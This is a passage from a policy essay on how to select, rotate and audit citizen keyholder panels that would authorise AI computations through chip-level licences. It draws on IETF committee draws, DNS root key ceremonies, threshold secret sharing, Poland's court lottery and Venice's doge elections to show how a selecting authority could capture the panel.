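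Gambhir and colleagues also found that preparing for large errors when the predictions were good usually did more harm than trusting predictions that were bad. Their theory covers people who leave together, but they tested a version in which people leave independently because they found the full algorithm for the opponent impractical.

Several keyholders might well leave at once, for example if someone published their names and threats followed. The quotas on a panel of 15 are small enough that rounding them is a serious problem. Starting with a larger panel would raise the odds of capture. If the authority selects 18 people in case three leave, and nobody does, the chance that at least ten are compliant is 2.1%, nearly six times the figure for 15. Extra members should therefore wait as alternates, without keys that count.

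### Grounds for removal

American trial lawyers can use a peremptory challenge to strike a potential juror, normally without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not use these challenges to exclude jurors because of their race. The prosecutor had struck all four black candidates, and an all-white jury had convicted James Batson. Under the ruling, the defendant must first point to circumstances that suggest discrimination. The prosecutor must then give a reason unrelated to race, and the judge decides whether the real motive was discrimination.

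A similar rule would do little for keyholders. *Batson* prohibits a particular motive but still lets lawyers strike someone who seems likely to vote the wrong way, which is the motive a keyholder scheme has to prevent. Even if the ban covered that motive, a judge would still have to tell real reasons from invented ones. An authority that can search two years of a member's absences, emails and expense claims will usually find a plausible reason to remove them.

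Statistics would not help much either. Suppose an authority removes five members from a panel with ten non-compliant members, and all five are non-compliant. If it had picked the five at random, this would have happened with probability

$$\binom{10}{5} \Big/ \binom{15}{5} = \frac{252}{3003} \approx 8\%$$

Even an auditor who knew exactly who was compliant would not have enough evidence to reach the usual 5% significance level, although the authority had gone from five signatures to ten.

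Taking the decision away from the authority altogether is safer. The law should list the grounds for removal in advance and limit them to facts that somebody else records, such as a criminal conviction or a job with an AI company. An electoral court or similar body should rule on each case without knowing who the successor would be. The list should not include "misconduct" or "loss of confidence", since either can be applied to a member who keeps saying no.

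Inactivity is the hardest case. A panel needs to replace members who stop taking part, but the chips cannot distinguish a member who has disappeared from one who refuses to sign. A rule that removed anyone who missed three signatures would therefore also remove the members most determined to refuse. Members should be able to register a refusal, and only those who send neither an approval nor a refusal should count as inactive.

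The deadline for replying also needs care, because a keyholder who stays silent might be in hospital. An IETF volunteer was replaced after four days of silence. Someone other than the authority should make and record the contact attempts. Otherwise, the authority could write to an old address and report that nobody answered.

### The committee that was drawn twice

A redraw can remove most of the panel at once. In August 2006 Lange (2006), chair of that year's IETF nominating committee, announced ten members drawn from a list of 69 volunteers. The seed for the draw came from the number of shares traded in 12 companies on 15 August. It then emerged that the list had gone out late and included a member of the Internet Architecture Board, who was not allowed to serve.

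That person had not been selected. Under Eastlake's rules, the chair would have left the name on the list and skipped it if it came up, so all ten members would have kept their seats. Lange decided instead to delete the name and draw again, using trading in the same 12 companies on 31 August. He announced this the day before, when nobody could know the new numbers. Two of the original ten were selected again, which is roughly the number expected by chance, since each had about a 15% chance of selection in the second draw.

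The engineers argued for days about the chair's decision to restart the selection. John Leslie objected that restarting made it no more random than skipping the ineligible name would have. He also argued that a restart would make people suspect someone disliked the first result, and that it was unfair to members who had already changed their plans. He did not dispute the chair's authority to restart.

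Jeffrey Hutzelman made the best argument on the other side, and Shockey (2006) quotes him at length in *Now there seems to be lack of communicaiton here*. Hutzelman argued that because the list was late, nobody could challenge a volunteer's eligibility before the share data appeared. He had thought of asking for new random data on those grounds even before anyone found the ineligible name. Shockey, who won a seat in the first draw and lost it in the second, criticised the lack of consultation but thought people should respect the decision.

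Phillip Hallam-Baker argued that either fault would have been harmless alone, but together they left every option open to suspicion. Because the list was late, an observer could suspect that someone had added the extra name after seeing the share data, to change the result. Deleting the name and keeping the old data would let the organiser choose between two known committees. Without the name, the first hash would have given the first seat to number 23 on the shortened list instead of number 9 on the original. A rerun with new data gave the organiser a second try.

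Lange's second draw was sound in itself, since he fixed the list and the source of the seed beforehand. Its weakness is that he decided to hold it after seeing the first result. Nothing suggests that he had a bad reason, but no one could rule one out from the public record.

How much a redraw helps the authority depends on its goal. In the continuing example, one optional redraw raises its chance of getting a panel it can control only from 0.4% to 0.7%. Its chance of getting six compliant members, enough to block any computation, rises from 28% to 48%. If it mainly wants to remove one troublesome keyholder, redrawing 15 people from a pool of 100 will exclude that person 85% of the time.

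### When to draw again

In *ietf nomcon fiasco* (2006), Hallam-Baker also proposed making such errors less damaging by giving each volunteer a separate score, calculated from the seed and the volunteer's email address, and selecting the ten volunteers with the highest scores. Removing an ineligible person then leaves everyone else's score unchanged, so at most one seat goes to someone else.

His version would also allow late additions, because anyone wrongly left off the list could still receive a score. That is risky for keyholders, because someone who knew the seed could invent email addresses for an ally until one scored high enough. With 15 seats and a pool of 100, this would take about seven tries. Each volunteer therefore needs an identifier that nobody can change once the seed is known. Scoring volunteers separately also ignores quotas, so a scheme with quotas would still need a selection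 algorithm.

Many errors can be corrected without new random numbers. In 2022 the chair running the IETF's selection used a different list from the one he had posted. He reran the algorithm on the list posted on 25 July, apologised in *Corrected announcement of NomCom members* (Salz, 2022), and opened a two-week challenge period. According to the IETF's announcement, several people verified the result. The posted list settled which names belonged in the calculation, whereas in 2006 no list had been public early enough to do so.

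A keyholder law could turn this difference into a rule. If the authority published the correct list, program and seed but made a mistake in the calculation, it would repeat the calculation with the same inputs. If the list included an ineligible person, it would skip that person. It would draw a new seed only if the original was known before the list was final, or if someone tampered with the source of randomness. An outside body should decide whether either condition applies, and should name the new source before that source produces the values to be used.

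The same body should check the list before the first seed appears, when a delay does almost no harm. Lange knew that his list was late. If he had moved the draw to a later trading day before any numbers were out, volunteers would have had time to spot the ineligible name, and nobody could have accused him of delaying because he disliked the result.

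## From a drawn name to a working key

The draw produces 15 names, but the chips respond only to keys. The registrar is the part of the selecting authority that registers those keys. Published designs for chip licences address some of the technical problems, but they assume that the signers are regulators or states, so any conclusions drawn from them about a rotating panel of citizens are inferences.

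### Where the chip keeps its public key

In the basic arrangement that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip holds the licence provider's public key in memory that nobody can modify. Otherwise, an owner could load a different public key and sign their own licences. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how several parties could issue licences together.

In Petrie's 2025 design, the manufacturer builds the public key into the circuit. Petrie prefers this to writing the key into the chip after it is made, because someone could write the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. In Petrie's 2024 design, the key is in the firmware, which the chip loads only if the manufacturer has signed it and it is not outdated.

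These protections work well for a permanent regulator but not for keyholders with two-year terms. If a chip stays in use for five years, the third panel will be in office by the end. Either the chip must be able to accept new public keys, or the key must stay the same while the people who hold it change.

### Updating the accepted keys

If the chips can accept new keys, a change of panel might work like this:

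1. Each new keyholder creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key and gives the public key to the registrar.
2. The registrar checks the person's identity against the result of the draw and asks for a test signature, which shows that the person holds the matching private key.
3. The registrar writes a list of the 15 public keys, with the threshold, an expiry date and a version number.
4. Whoever holds the update key signs the list.
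5. Each chip checks that signature and the version number, then replaces its old list.

If the holder of the update key signs a list of 15 keys of its own, the chips will accept those keys and the citizens' signatures will stop working. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip manufacturer would have this power, because new firmware can contain a new public key. Petrie warns that someone could steal the manufacturer's signing key or get an employee to create a modified version of the firmware. Chip makers also have a conflict of interest that makes them a poor choice to decide on licences or to replace the people who do.

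Later designs divide the update power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate security processor for AI chips, with rules that anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could control. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that an update should be possible only if the required parties authorise it. In the basic version described in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), those parties are major states or groups of states. Their public keys go into the processor during assembly, and all of them must sign each update. This is much safer than relying on one company, but if the states could also sign a new list of keyholders, they would outrank the citizens.

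The outgoing panel could approve its successor instead. The key that secures the internet's domain names changes in a similar way. The current key signs a set of keys that includes the new one, according to slides published by DNS-OARC, a research centre for the domain name system. The latest new key appeared on 11 January 2025, and software that follows the automatic procedure was due to trust it from 10 February. It was scheduled to start signing on 11 October 2026, which left plenty of time to find mistakes.

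If ten members of the outgoing panel had to sign the new list, there would be no higher key to steal. But six members who wanted to stay could refuse to sign, and a captured panel could install 15 allies, who could then choose their own successors. In the continuing example, an honest draw gives the authority a controlling panel only 0.4% of the time, but the chance of at least one in ten panels is 3.6%, and one would be enough for permanent control. Requiring an electoral court's signature as well would prevent this, as long as the court checked the list against the draw. However, either the court or the old panel could then block the change.

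The old list also needs an expiry date, because an owner could otherwise skip the update and keep using signatures from the former panel. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each update last about three months by the device's own clock, after which the device locks. If the approvers can't agree on a new update, a majority could extend the current one.

Aarne and Petrie warn that some approvers could agree to new rules and then secretly extend the old ones for their own data centres, where the chips would have no way to detect that an update existed. In a keyholder scheme, a secret extension would leave the former panel in charge of those chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest making chips prove which version they are running, and keeping each approver's private key in a device that records what it has signed and refuses to sign a conflicting version. They leave the details to future research.

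### Passing the same key to a new panel

If the public key is part of the circuit, the private key cannot change either. The citizens would hold it in shares and pass it on. *DNSSEC Key Restore* (Obser and Pels, 2025) describes secret sharing as splitting a key into *n* pieces so that any *m* of them can restore it.

For example, suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Take a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and has a random slope, here 4:

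$$y = 7 + 4x$$

The three people receive the heights of the line at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Two points determine a line, so any two people can work out where it crosses the vertical axis. The first two calculate 2 × 11 − 15 = 7. One person has only one point, and a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. A threshold of ten uses a curve that takes ten points to determine. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Threshold signing lets the members sign without ever reassembling the secret.

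Whoever splits an existing key has seen all of it. The first panel can avoid this by having each member choose a random number, split it among all 15 members, and add up the pieces received. The private key is the total of the 15 random numbers, and nobody knows that total. The panel would have to do this before the factory made the chips, since the matching public key is built into the circuit.

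Resharing gives a new panel fresh shares of the same secret. In the small example, it takes three steps:

1. Two old members each split their own share with a new random line. The first uses 11 + 3*x* and the second uses 15 + 5*x*.
2. They send one point to each new member. The first sends 14, 17 and 20, and the second sends 20, 25 and 30.
3. Each new member doubles the first number and subtracts the second. Their new shares are 8, 9 and 10.

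These shares lie on the line 7 + *x*, so any two new members can recover the 7, and nobody had to reveal it during the handover. An old share does not work with a new one. Combining the first old share with the second new share gives 2 × 11 − 9 = 13 instead of 7.

On the real panel, ten old members would have to take part, so six could prevent the handover by refusing. The registrar could also exploit the handover, even though the chips never receive a new list. Old members would encrypt each piece with the recipient's public key, which they would get from the registrar. If the registrar supplied its own public keys in place of ten recipients' keys, it could read the pieces, work out ten shares and unlock the chips. It could then send the pieces on to the rightful members, who would suspect nothing because their shares would work. The old and new members should therefore check each other's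 keys in person.

### Former keyholders who keep their shares

Resharing does not cancel the old shares. In the example, the old shares 11 and 15 still give 7. The drand randomness network has the same problem with its former operators. Ten members of a past panel who kept their shares could go on unlocking computations as long as the chips lasted, and the chips could not distinguish their signature from the current panel's. A former member who wipes a device in front of witnesses still cannot prove that no copy exists.

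Former keyholders may also be easier to bribe, since nobody is watching them any more. If each would sell a share with probability 50%, there is a 15% chance that at least ten members of a given panel would sell. With three past panels, the chance that at least one has that many sellers is 39%. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft. This would also make old shares worthless once the chips in their batch went out of use.

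The panel should reshare the key whenever a seat changes hands. If the departing member's share were instead copied to a successor, both people could use it. If 30% of people are compliant and every seat changes hands once, the chance that at least one of a seat's two holders is compliant is 51%. The authority would then have a 17% chance of finding ten usable shares, compared with 0.4% for the original panel.

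### The internet's root key

Volunteers from outside the operating organisation already help to guard the top key for the internet's root zone, the top level of the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that this key signs other keys, which sign the zone's contents so that computers can verify them. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates the top key under a contract from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, and publishes its rules through IANA.

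The operator chooses the volunteers, called Trusted Community Representatives. ICANN picked the first 21 from statements of interest, according to IANA's *TCR Selection 2010* (2010). IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* calls for integrity, knowledge of the domain name system and geographic diversity, and excludes people from PTI, ICANN and Verisign, which help manage the root zone. The operator publishes the names of those it selects but normally keeps the other candidates' names confidential. It can dismiss an officer who misses a full year of ceremonies, and can retire officers after five years on a schedule it sets, but IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists some who served for 14 or 15 years.

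Fourteen of the representatives are crypto officers, seven for each of two secure sites. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* says that each officer keeps a key to a safe deposit box, which holds credentials for the signing device. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), opening any box also requires a guard key held by a staff member. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven officers to activate the device.

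Another seven representatives keep smart cards with shares of a key that decrypts the backups. Recovery takes five of the seven, and all seven must prove every year that they still have their shares. Five of them could not sign anything on their own, because the operator keeps the encrypted backups.

The operator also controls the buildings and the signing devices, and keeps the list of officers and their box keys. The policy gives the PIN for every smart card as 11223344. If the operator forced open three boxes, it would apparently have everything needed to activate a signing device. The safeguards against this are locks, rules and witnesses rather than cryptography.

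Many people witness the key signing ceremonies. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) reports that representatives and external auditors attend alongside ICANN and Verisign staff. Staff work in a restricted inner area while the others watch. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* provides the scripts, audit logs and photographs for anyone to check.

This is good evidence that outsiders can make the handling of a key hard to falsify. It is weaker evidence about whether they could resist an operator who wanted a particular decision. Verisign prepares the file of keys for signature a month or two before each ceremony, and the policy allows the root key to do little except sign such files. The representatives confirm that a routine task was done properly, whereas compute keyholders would have to decide whether a computation should run.

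The pandemic showed what happens when the volunteer representatives are unavailable. Slides from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, attribute delays to a planned key change in 2020 and 2021 to travel restrictions. In April 2020 the operator amended its policy so that it could create signatures further in advance and store them. The current version requires consent from the organisations that operate the root zone's keys and approval from their executives, but it does not require the representatives' consent.

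Storing signatures is reasonable when everyone agrees that the next one should be issued. But a stock of signed AI licences would let whoever held it run computations that the current panel had not approved. Petrie's 2025 design would prevent this because nobody can sign its licences in advance, whereas his 2024 design lets owners save licences for later.

### When another key outranks the panel

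A registrar can override the citizens if it gets enough of its own keys accepted in their names. If five panel members are compliant, it needs only five false keys to reach the ten that unlock the chips. The members whose keys were replaced would find out when their signatures failed. The registrar could also give members devices with the keys already installed and keep copies, which the members might never discover. Ten copies would unlock the chips without any compliant members. Keyholders should therefore create their own keys, on devices that the registrar did not choose, and confirm that the right public keys are on the list before it takes effect.

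Whoever holds an update key can override the panel if they can change the accepted keys, the threshold or the signature-checking program without the panel's consent. Aarne and Petrie would like chips to limit what future updates can do, but say that broad rules, such as one against favouring particular states, are hard to express precisely. A minimum of ten signatures is much easier to express, but it would protect the panel only if updates could not change either the minimum or the way new keyholders join the list.

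A keyholder scheme will probably need an emergency procedure. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2023), the loss of the root key leads to an emergency replacement, while the absence of officers can trigger a separate recovery procedure. If a chip has a fixed public key, that key can't be replaced. Petrie warns that losing every copy of the private key would permanently disable the chips, and recommends encrypted backups in several places. But anyone who can decrypt a complete backup can sign alone, so a keyholder scheme should back up the shares separately and never the whole key.

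An emergency key outranks the panel if it can start a computation that the panel has refused. A key that can only stop chips gives its holder a veto, which is a great deal of power but does not let them run anything. Aarne and Petrie also discuss a baseline that would always allow small computations, even after a chip's current rules expired. That would make a missed signature less disruptive and weaken the case for an emergency key that can start large computations. They expect the baseline to be very difficult to build into early versions, which are also the versions most likely to need emergency repairs.

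## Auditing the draw and dividing control of it

After a keyholder draw, an auditor will usually have a list of volunteers, a program, a seed and 15 names. Running the program again to check that it produces the same names gives some reassurance, but it would miss most of the methods described so far, because they work by changing the program's inputs.

### What a rerun proves

An authority that calls its draw fair is making three separate claims:

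1. It ran the published algorithm with the published seed.
2. It ran the algorithm on the right list, meaning the eligible people who actually volunteered.
3. It made that list honestly, with fair invitations, eligibility rules and quotas.

A rerun of the draw settles the first claim but only part of the second. If the authority published a commitment to the list before the seed existed, the rerun shows that nobody changed the list afterwards, though the list may already have been wrong. The rerun provides no evidence on the third claim.

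An honest draw from the pool of 100 volunteers, 30 of them compliant, gives the authority a controlling panel 0.17% of the time. If, before committing to the list, the authority adds 40 allies who never received an invitation, half of the 140 people are compliant and the chance rises to about 14%. Anyone who reruns the program will still get the announced panel, so rerunning it does not reveal the added names.

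| Claim | What a rerun shows | What else an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The authority ran the published algorithm | Everything, if the seed came from an outside source named in advance | Nothing |
| It used the right list | That the list matches the earlier commitment | Proof that real volunteers are on it and nobody else is |
| It made the list honestly | Nothing | Records of the source list, the invitations, the refusals and the quotas |

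Baharav and Flanigan define transparency as the public's ability to confirm that the selection is random and that organisers are not "stacking the panel behind the scenes". With a numbered list of panels, like the one in Michigan, the public can check every volunteer's chance of selection. But an outsider cannot tell from the list whether a volunteer is an ordinary member of the public who answered a letter or a relative of the selecting authority.

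### Checking a list that nobody may read

A single hash of the whole list hides the names from bribers, but only auditors who see the list can check what is in it. Cryptography offers a partial way round this, in which each volunteer can confirm their own place without seeing anyone else's. The usual structure is called a Merkle tree:

1. The authority writes an entry for each volunteer, adds a long random number to it and hashes the two together. Without the random number, anyone could hash every name on the electoral roll and see which ones matched.
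2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash is left. For 100 volunteers this takes seven rounds.
3. It publishes that last hash, the root, before the seed exists.
4. It sends each volunteer their own entry, their random number and the seven other hashes they need to recalculate the root.

A volunteer whose calculation produces the published root knows that the committed list includes them. They can also check whether the authority correctly recorded their age and education, which the quotas depend on. If the authority left out ten volunteers, and each had a 20% chance of checking, there would be an 89% chance that at least one would notice. That person would still have to prove that they volunteered, so the authority should sign a receipt for every acceptance.

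These proofs of inclusion catch deletions but not additions. In the example with 40 extra allies, the proofs work for every ally as well as every genuine volunteer.

To catch the allies, inspectors with access to sealed records have to compare the list with the record of who was sent a letter. If they picked ten of the 140 entries at random, they would find at least one uninvited person 97% of the time. If only five allies were added to the honest pool of 100, ten checks would find one about 40% of the time. But five allies raise the chance of a controlling panel only to about 0.5%, so a modest sample protects well against the frauds that matter most. The inspectors should use a public random number to pick the entries, since an authority that picked them would avoid the allies.

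Anyone who can open the sealed file can also sell its contents. The authority could encrypt it so that, say, three of five inspectors must cooperate to read it, and could log each time they do. Publishing the file when the panel's term ends would allow a fuller check and might deter fraud, but that check would come two years late. Publication could also expose former keyholders, who may still have usable shares of the key.

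Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, would reduce the number of people who need to see the names. The authority could prove that it has a list matching the published root, that every entry carries a signature from the office that drew the invitations, and that the published program and seed select the people who registered these 15 keys. Anybody could check the proof without learning any names.

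This would establish the first claim and most of the second, but only for the conditions included in the statement being proved. If the statement did not require every entry to belong to a different person, an ally could appear on the list 20 times and the proof would still be valid. It would also be valid if the invitation office had signed 40 false invitations. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the calculation it describes, which is a serious drawback with an algorithm as computationally demanding as MaxEntropy. And while anyone can count how many panels a volunteer is on, few citizens could judge whether the proof established what the authority claimed.

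### Poland's lottery for judges

Since January 2018, Poland's justice ministry has run a lottery that assigns cases in the ordinary courts to judges. Outsiders want to check the system, which is known by its Polish initials, SLPS.

Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm* describes how courts assigned cases before a 2017 law computerised the process. Courts normally assigned cases in order of arrival, and in criminal cases they used a list of judges that the parties could see. For the most serious crimes, the prosecutor or the defence could ask for a draw and had the right to attend. The 2017 law introduced a computerised draw and let the justice minister set its rules by regulation.

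Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021) mentions press reports that the system had repeatedly given the same judge politically sensitive trials of the same person. This is weak evidence of rigging. If ten judges are equally likely to get each case, three cases against one defendant will all go to the same judge 1% of the time, and a national court system has many such defendants. But people outside the ministry couldn't check whether these assignments were due to chance.

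Watchdog Polska asked for the source code and lost its first court case over it. In December 2018, the provincial administrative court in Warsaw held that the code was only a technical tool and that publishing it might help outsiders interfere with the draw. It thought professional bodies such as the state audit office (NIK) should do the checking, rather than citizens. NIK did examine the system as part of a review of court computer projects.

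Moje Państwo had more success by asking for the algorithm instead. After a four-year case, Poland's Supreme Administrative Court ruled in 2021 that a step-by-step description of how the system picks a judge is public information, and the ministry published 46 pages. DELab UW's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as public information* points out that the court did not decide whether the source code was also public or how the ministry should disclose the algorithm.

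According to the Polish Ministry of Justice's *Algorytm losowania utworzony na podstawie dokumentacji analitycznej v111* (2021), the system draws from the judges with the lowest "assignment cost" and takes its random number from a hardware generator. So even if outsiders had the source code and knew exactly how the draw was supposed to work, they could not repeat one.

Jan Żankowski, an engineer who reviewed the document for Moje Państwo Foundation, said that people could fully trust the system only if the ministry also published the inputs, such as the list of judges and their coefficients, and used a public source of randomness, such as a lottery or share prices. Otherwise, people could reasonably suspect that the ministry's computer was running different code, or that someone had repeated a draw until it picked the judge they wanted. He also wanted to know who controlled a setting labelled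 "Exclude from the draw". This setting matters because whoever controls it could keep a judge from being chosen even if the draw itself is random.

### What outsiders can see now

The Polish Ministry of Justice has become more open since then. It lets people look up the report on a draw by case number, and since October 2024 it has released reports in bulk as open data. It has also updated its description of the algorithm to cover version 1.18, which has been in use since June 2025 and takes its input data from the system's own database. Polish courts assign so many cases that an outsider could use the bulk data to test whether some judges get certain types of case too often, without repeating any draws. A keyholder scheme would draw one panel every couple of years, so an auditor would never collect enough results for that test and would need to be able to repeat the draw.

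The inputs are harder to check. Mazur (2025), an undersecretary of state at the ministry, told parliament that court staff still set some parameters by hand and that full automation is impossible. He listed nine faults found since December 2023 and described them as not critical, unlike the serious errors of the system's first year. One let a few old cases go through the draw a second time. Another left absent judges out when a colleague's cases were redistributed, and took about a month to fix. Testers also found a sequence of steps that could reduce a three-judge panel to one judge, though the ministry knew of no court where this had happened.

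Mazur also said the ministry had ordered a security audit, including a source code review, to be finished by 10 January 2026. Such an audit can find faults like the accidental second draw, but it cannot confirm that an operator entered a judge's absences truthfully last March.

The courts have accepted in principle that these inputs are public, but access still depends on who is asking. In *II SAB/Lu 183/25* (Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Lublinie, 2026), a former defendant in a criminal case asked how the system had picked the judge for his appeal. He requested the operators' identities, the judge's days of absence, the cost assigned to the case, the pool of judges and each one's workload before the draw. The administrative court in Lublin agreed that such figures are part of the mechanism and generally public, but turned him down because he wanted them for his own case and freedom-of-information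 law exists to serve the public interest. It said he could read the report of the draw in the court file and challenge the judge through criminal procedure.

This rule makes some sense because courts don't want two parallel routes to the same documents, but it would be a bad rule for keyholder draws. Volunteers who were not selected, and companies whose requests the panel refused, have the strongest reasons to check the draw and are the most likely to do the work. A keyholder law should give them the right to see the records, whatever their motives.

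### Two judges out of three

The Polish Ministry of Justice reduced the role of the lottery in a rule change made on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 November. Where three judges hear a case, the system now has to draw only the lead judge. The other two join under rules that the court's president sets after consulting a council of the court's judges. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, said that drawing all three had prolonged proceedings and left judges running between hearings (300Polityka, 2025).

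Brussels Signal's *In Tusk's Poland, justice isn't blind* (2025), an opinion piece hostile to the government, argues that this amounts to choosing two judges by hand. It also alleges that officials had already been using illness, leave and repeated draws to get the panels they wanted. In a later presentation, however, the Polish Ministry of Justice says that a court president who departs from the lottery must use open rules that apply equally to everyone, such as assigning cases from an alphabetical list as they arrive. The ministry also says there have been practically no complaints after a year, though it is assessing its own reform.

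The two accounts may describe different courts, depending on how strict each president's rules are. A fixed alphabetical order removes most of the president's discretion but makes the panel predictable, so someone who can choose when to file a case may also be able to choose the judges. Under either account, two judges can outvote the one who was drawn. Likewise, if the lottery fills only five of the 15 keyholder seats, whoever fills the other ten can unlock the chips without anyone the lottery picked.

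Poland's system is also a warning about divisions of labour that exist mostly on paper. Court staff enter the data and a central computer makes the draw, but the same minister sets the rules and is responsible for the computer, so neither the courts nor the computer is much of a check on the minister.

### Ten rounds in Venice

The Republic of Venice divided up a selection much further. From 1268 until it fell in 1797, the republic chose its doge, who held the highest office for life, by alternating lots and votes. Molinari (2018), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, describes the ten rounds, which started from the Great Council, an assembly of male aristocrats that grew from 480 members to more than 2,000.

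| Round | Method | People left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot, among council members aged 30 or over | 30 |
| 2 | Lot | 9 |
| 3 | The 9 nominate, and 7 must approve each name | 40 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 |
| 5 | The 12 nominate, and 9 must approve each name | 25 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 |
| 7 | The 9 nominate, and 7 must approve each name | 45 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 |
| 9 | The 11 nominate, and 9 must approve each name | 41 |
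| 10 | The 41 elect the doge with at least 25 votes | 1 |

No family could have more than one member on a committee, and a nominee's relatives could not vote. The lots also made bribery difficult, because someone who bribed a few of the 40 people nominated in round 3 could not know which 12 would serve in round 4.

Drawing lots does not help, however, once a faction has won a nominating round. If seven of the first nine men belonged to one faction, they could nominate 40 allies, and any 12 drawn from those would be allies too. The protection is that a faction rarely gets that many. If it has 30% of a large council, the chance that it has at least seven of nine is 0.43%, close to the chance of ten compliant keyholders out of 15. It would still have at least three members 54% of the time, enough to veto every name.

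Molinari studies a simpler version, in which a lot picks *c* delegates and they choose a winner with at least *t* votes. If *pₓ* is the chance that a minority faction gets *x* delegates, its chance of winning is

$$w = \sum_{x=c-t+1}^{t-1} p_x\,\frac{x}{c} \;+\; \sum_{x=t}^{c} p_x$$

The second sum covers the cases in which the faction has enough votes to win alone. The first covers the cases in which neither side does, so they have to negotiate. Molinari assumes that each side then wins with a probability equal to its share of the delegates. For a faction with 30% of a large assembly and nine delegates, the results are:

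| Votes needed out of 9 | Chance the faction can dictate the result | Total chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 22% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 30% |

A higher threshold makes it much harder for the faction to dictate the result but gives it more influence in negotiations. Choosing delegates by lot also removes a temptation to bribe that exists when the whole assembly votes. If four fifths of the assembly must agree, a faction gets a veto only once it reaches 20%, so one just short of that can win a veto by bribing a few members. When delegates are chosen by lot, each extra supporter changes the faction's chances only slightly.

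Molinari argues that these features may have contributed to the republic's stability. Venetian society may also deserve some of the credit, since Genoa, a similar maritime republic with stronger clans, was far less stable. Members of Venice's ruling class also knew who was related to whom, an advantage that a keyholder scheme lacks. For keyholders, the method looks more useful for appointing the head of the selecting authority than for choosing the panel. An office-holder can be a compromise between factions, and the supermajority rules push the committees towards such a candidate.

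### Strikes and seats that members fill

A legislature could instead divide the selection of the panel itself. One body would screen the volunteers, political leaders would remove some of those who passed, a lottery would fill some of the seats, and the people drawn would choose the rest. Each step gives someone a check on the others, but two of the steps can make the panel easier to capture.

Strikes work well only when both sides know the same amount about the volunteers. Suppose a shortlist of 60 includes 18 compliant people. With an honest draw for all 15 seats, the authority gets a controlling panel about 0.08% of the time. If its allies have 12 strikes and use them all on people who would refuse, the chance rises about eightfold, to 0.66%. If each side has six strikes and knows exactly whom to remove, the chance falls to about 0.002%. The authority is likely to know more than its opponents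 because it has the application forms. The law should therefore give everyone with a strike the same information, or not allow strikes.

Letting the first members choose the others is riskier. Suppose a lottery fills eight seats from a large pool that is 30% compliant, and those eight choose the remaining seven. If five votes are enough to choose them, five compliant members can add seven allies and have 12 signatures. This happens 5.8% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the lottery fills every seat.

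| Votes out of 8 needed to fill the other seats | Chance that compliant members can fill them alone |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 6 | 1.1% |
| 7 | 0.13% |

Requiring seven votes solves that problem but lets any two members prevent the panel from being completed. A pair of compliant members could do this about three quarters of the time. Letting members choose colleagues can be useful, for example to add expertise that the lot missed. But if the aim is to make the panel hard to capture, drawing all 15 seats is simpler and safer.

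### Candidates for the office

A **ministry** has staff, money and access to registers, but Poland illustrates the problem with using one. The government will often have a view about which computations should run, and little stops a minister who both writes the rules and controls the computer from acting on that view.

Courts are more independent in many countries and already select juries, but Connecticut's missing cities show that an independent court can still make clerical mistakes. A court that ran the draw might also have to rule on complaints about its own work. It would be better to keep courts for disputes, removals and changes to the rules.

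An independent commission can include members from rival parties and have the lottery as its only job, which makes it easier to monitor. Its independence depends on who appoints its members and who sets its budget. If one government can replace most of the members within a single term, the commission may soon follow that government's wishes as a ministry would.

Contractors such as the Sortition Foundation know the most about running these lotteries because they do it for a living. But they want to be hired again, and their customer is normally the government. They are a reasonable choice for sending letters and running software under fixed rules, as long as someone other than the customer can inspect the work, but they should not set those rules.

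The last candidate is a body itself drawn by lot. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy*, a draft that its author discussed on the blog Equality by Lot, proposes juries of 500 to 1,000 people who would sit briefly and choose among candidates nominated by elected legislators. Juries would also appoint the moderators of a sortition office, and a senate chosen by other juries would supervise them.

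Luck affects a large jury much less than a panel of keyholders. If 30% of the population is compliant, the chance of a compliant majority on a 500-person jury is practically zero. But size gives no protection against a biased pool. If the invitations produce a pool that is 60% compliant, a keyholder panel of 15 falls under the authority's control 40% of the time, while a jury of 500 would almost always have a compliant majority. Requiring two thirds of the jury to agree on an appointment reduces the chance that compliant jurors can decide it alone to about 0.1%. A jury that chooses the head of the selecting authority should therefore be large and need a supermajority.

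The draft would bar a standing body drawn by lot from running its own affairs. People who serve for a long time have interests that the public doesn't share, and might interfere with the selection of their successors or with their own pay. A jury that meets once has much less to gain. A critic in the same discussion objected that experts who write such rules in advance are imposing them on citizens, who can design the system themselves if they can be trusted to govern. The objection is fair for a legislature, which can correct its mistakes later. But a captured panel of keyholders could approve computations that nobody can undo, so some rules have to exist before the first panel does.

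### Who selects the selector

If a jury appoints the selecting authority, somebody has to send the jury's invitations and draw its names, and whoever does so has the same opportunities the authority had. Adding another jury to supervise that draw creates the same problem for the new jury. In the discussion of the draft, a commenter raised a similar objection about the supposedly neutral moderators who would guide a jury, citing the old question of who guards the guardians.

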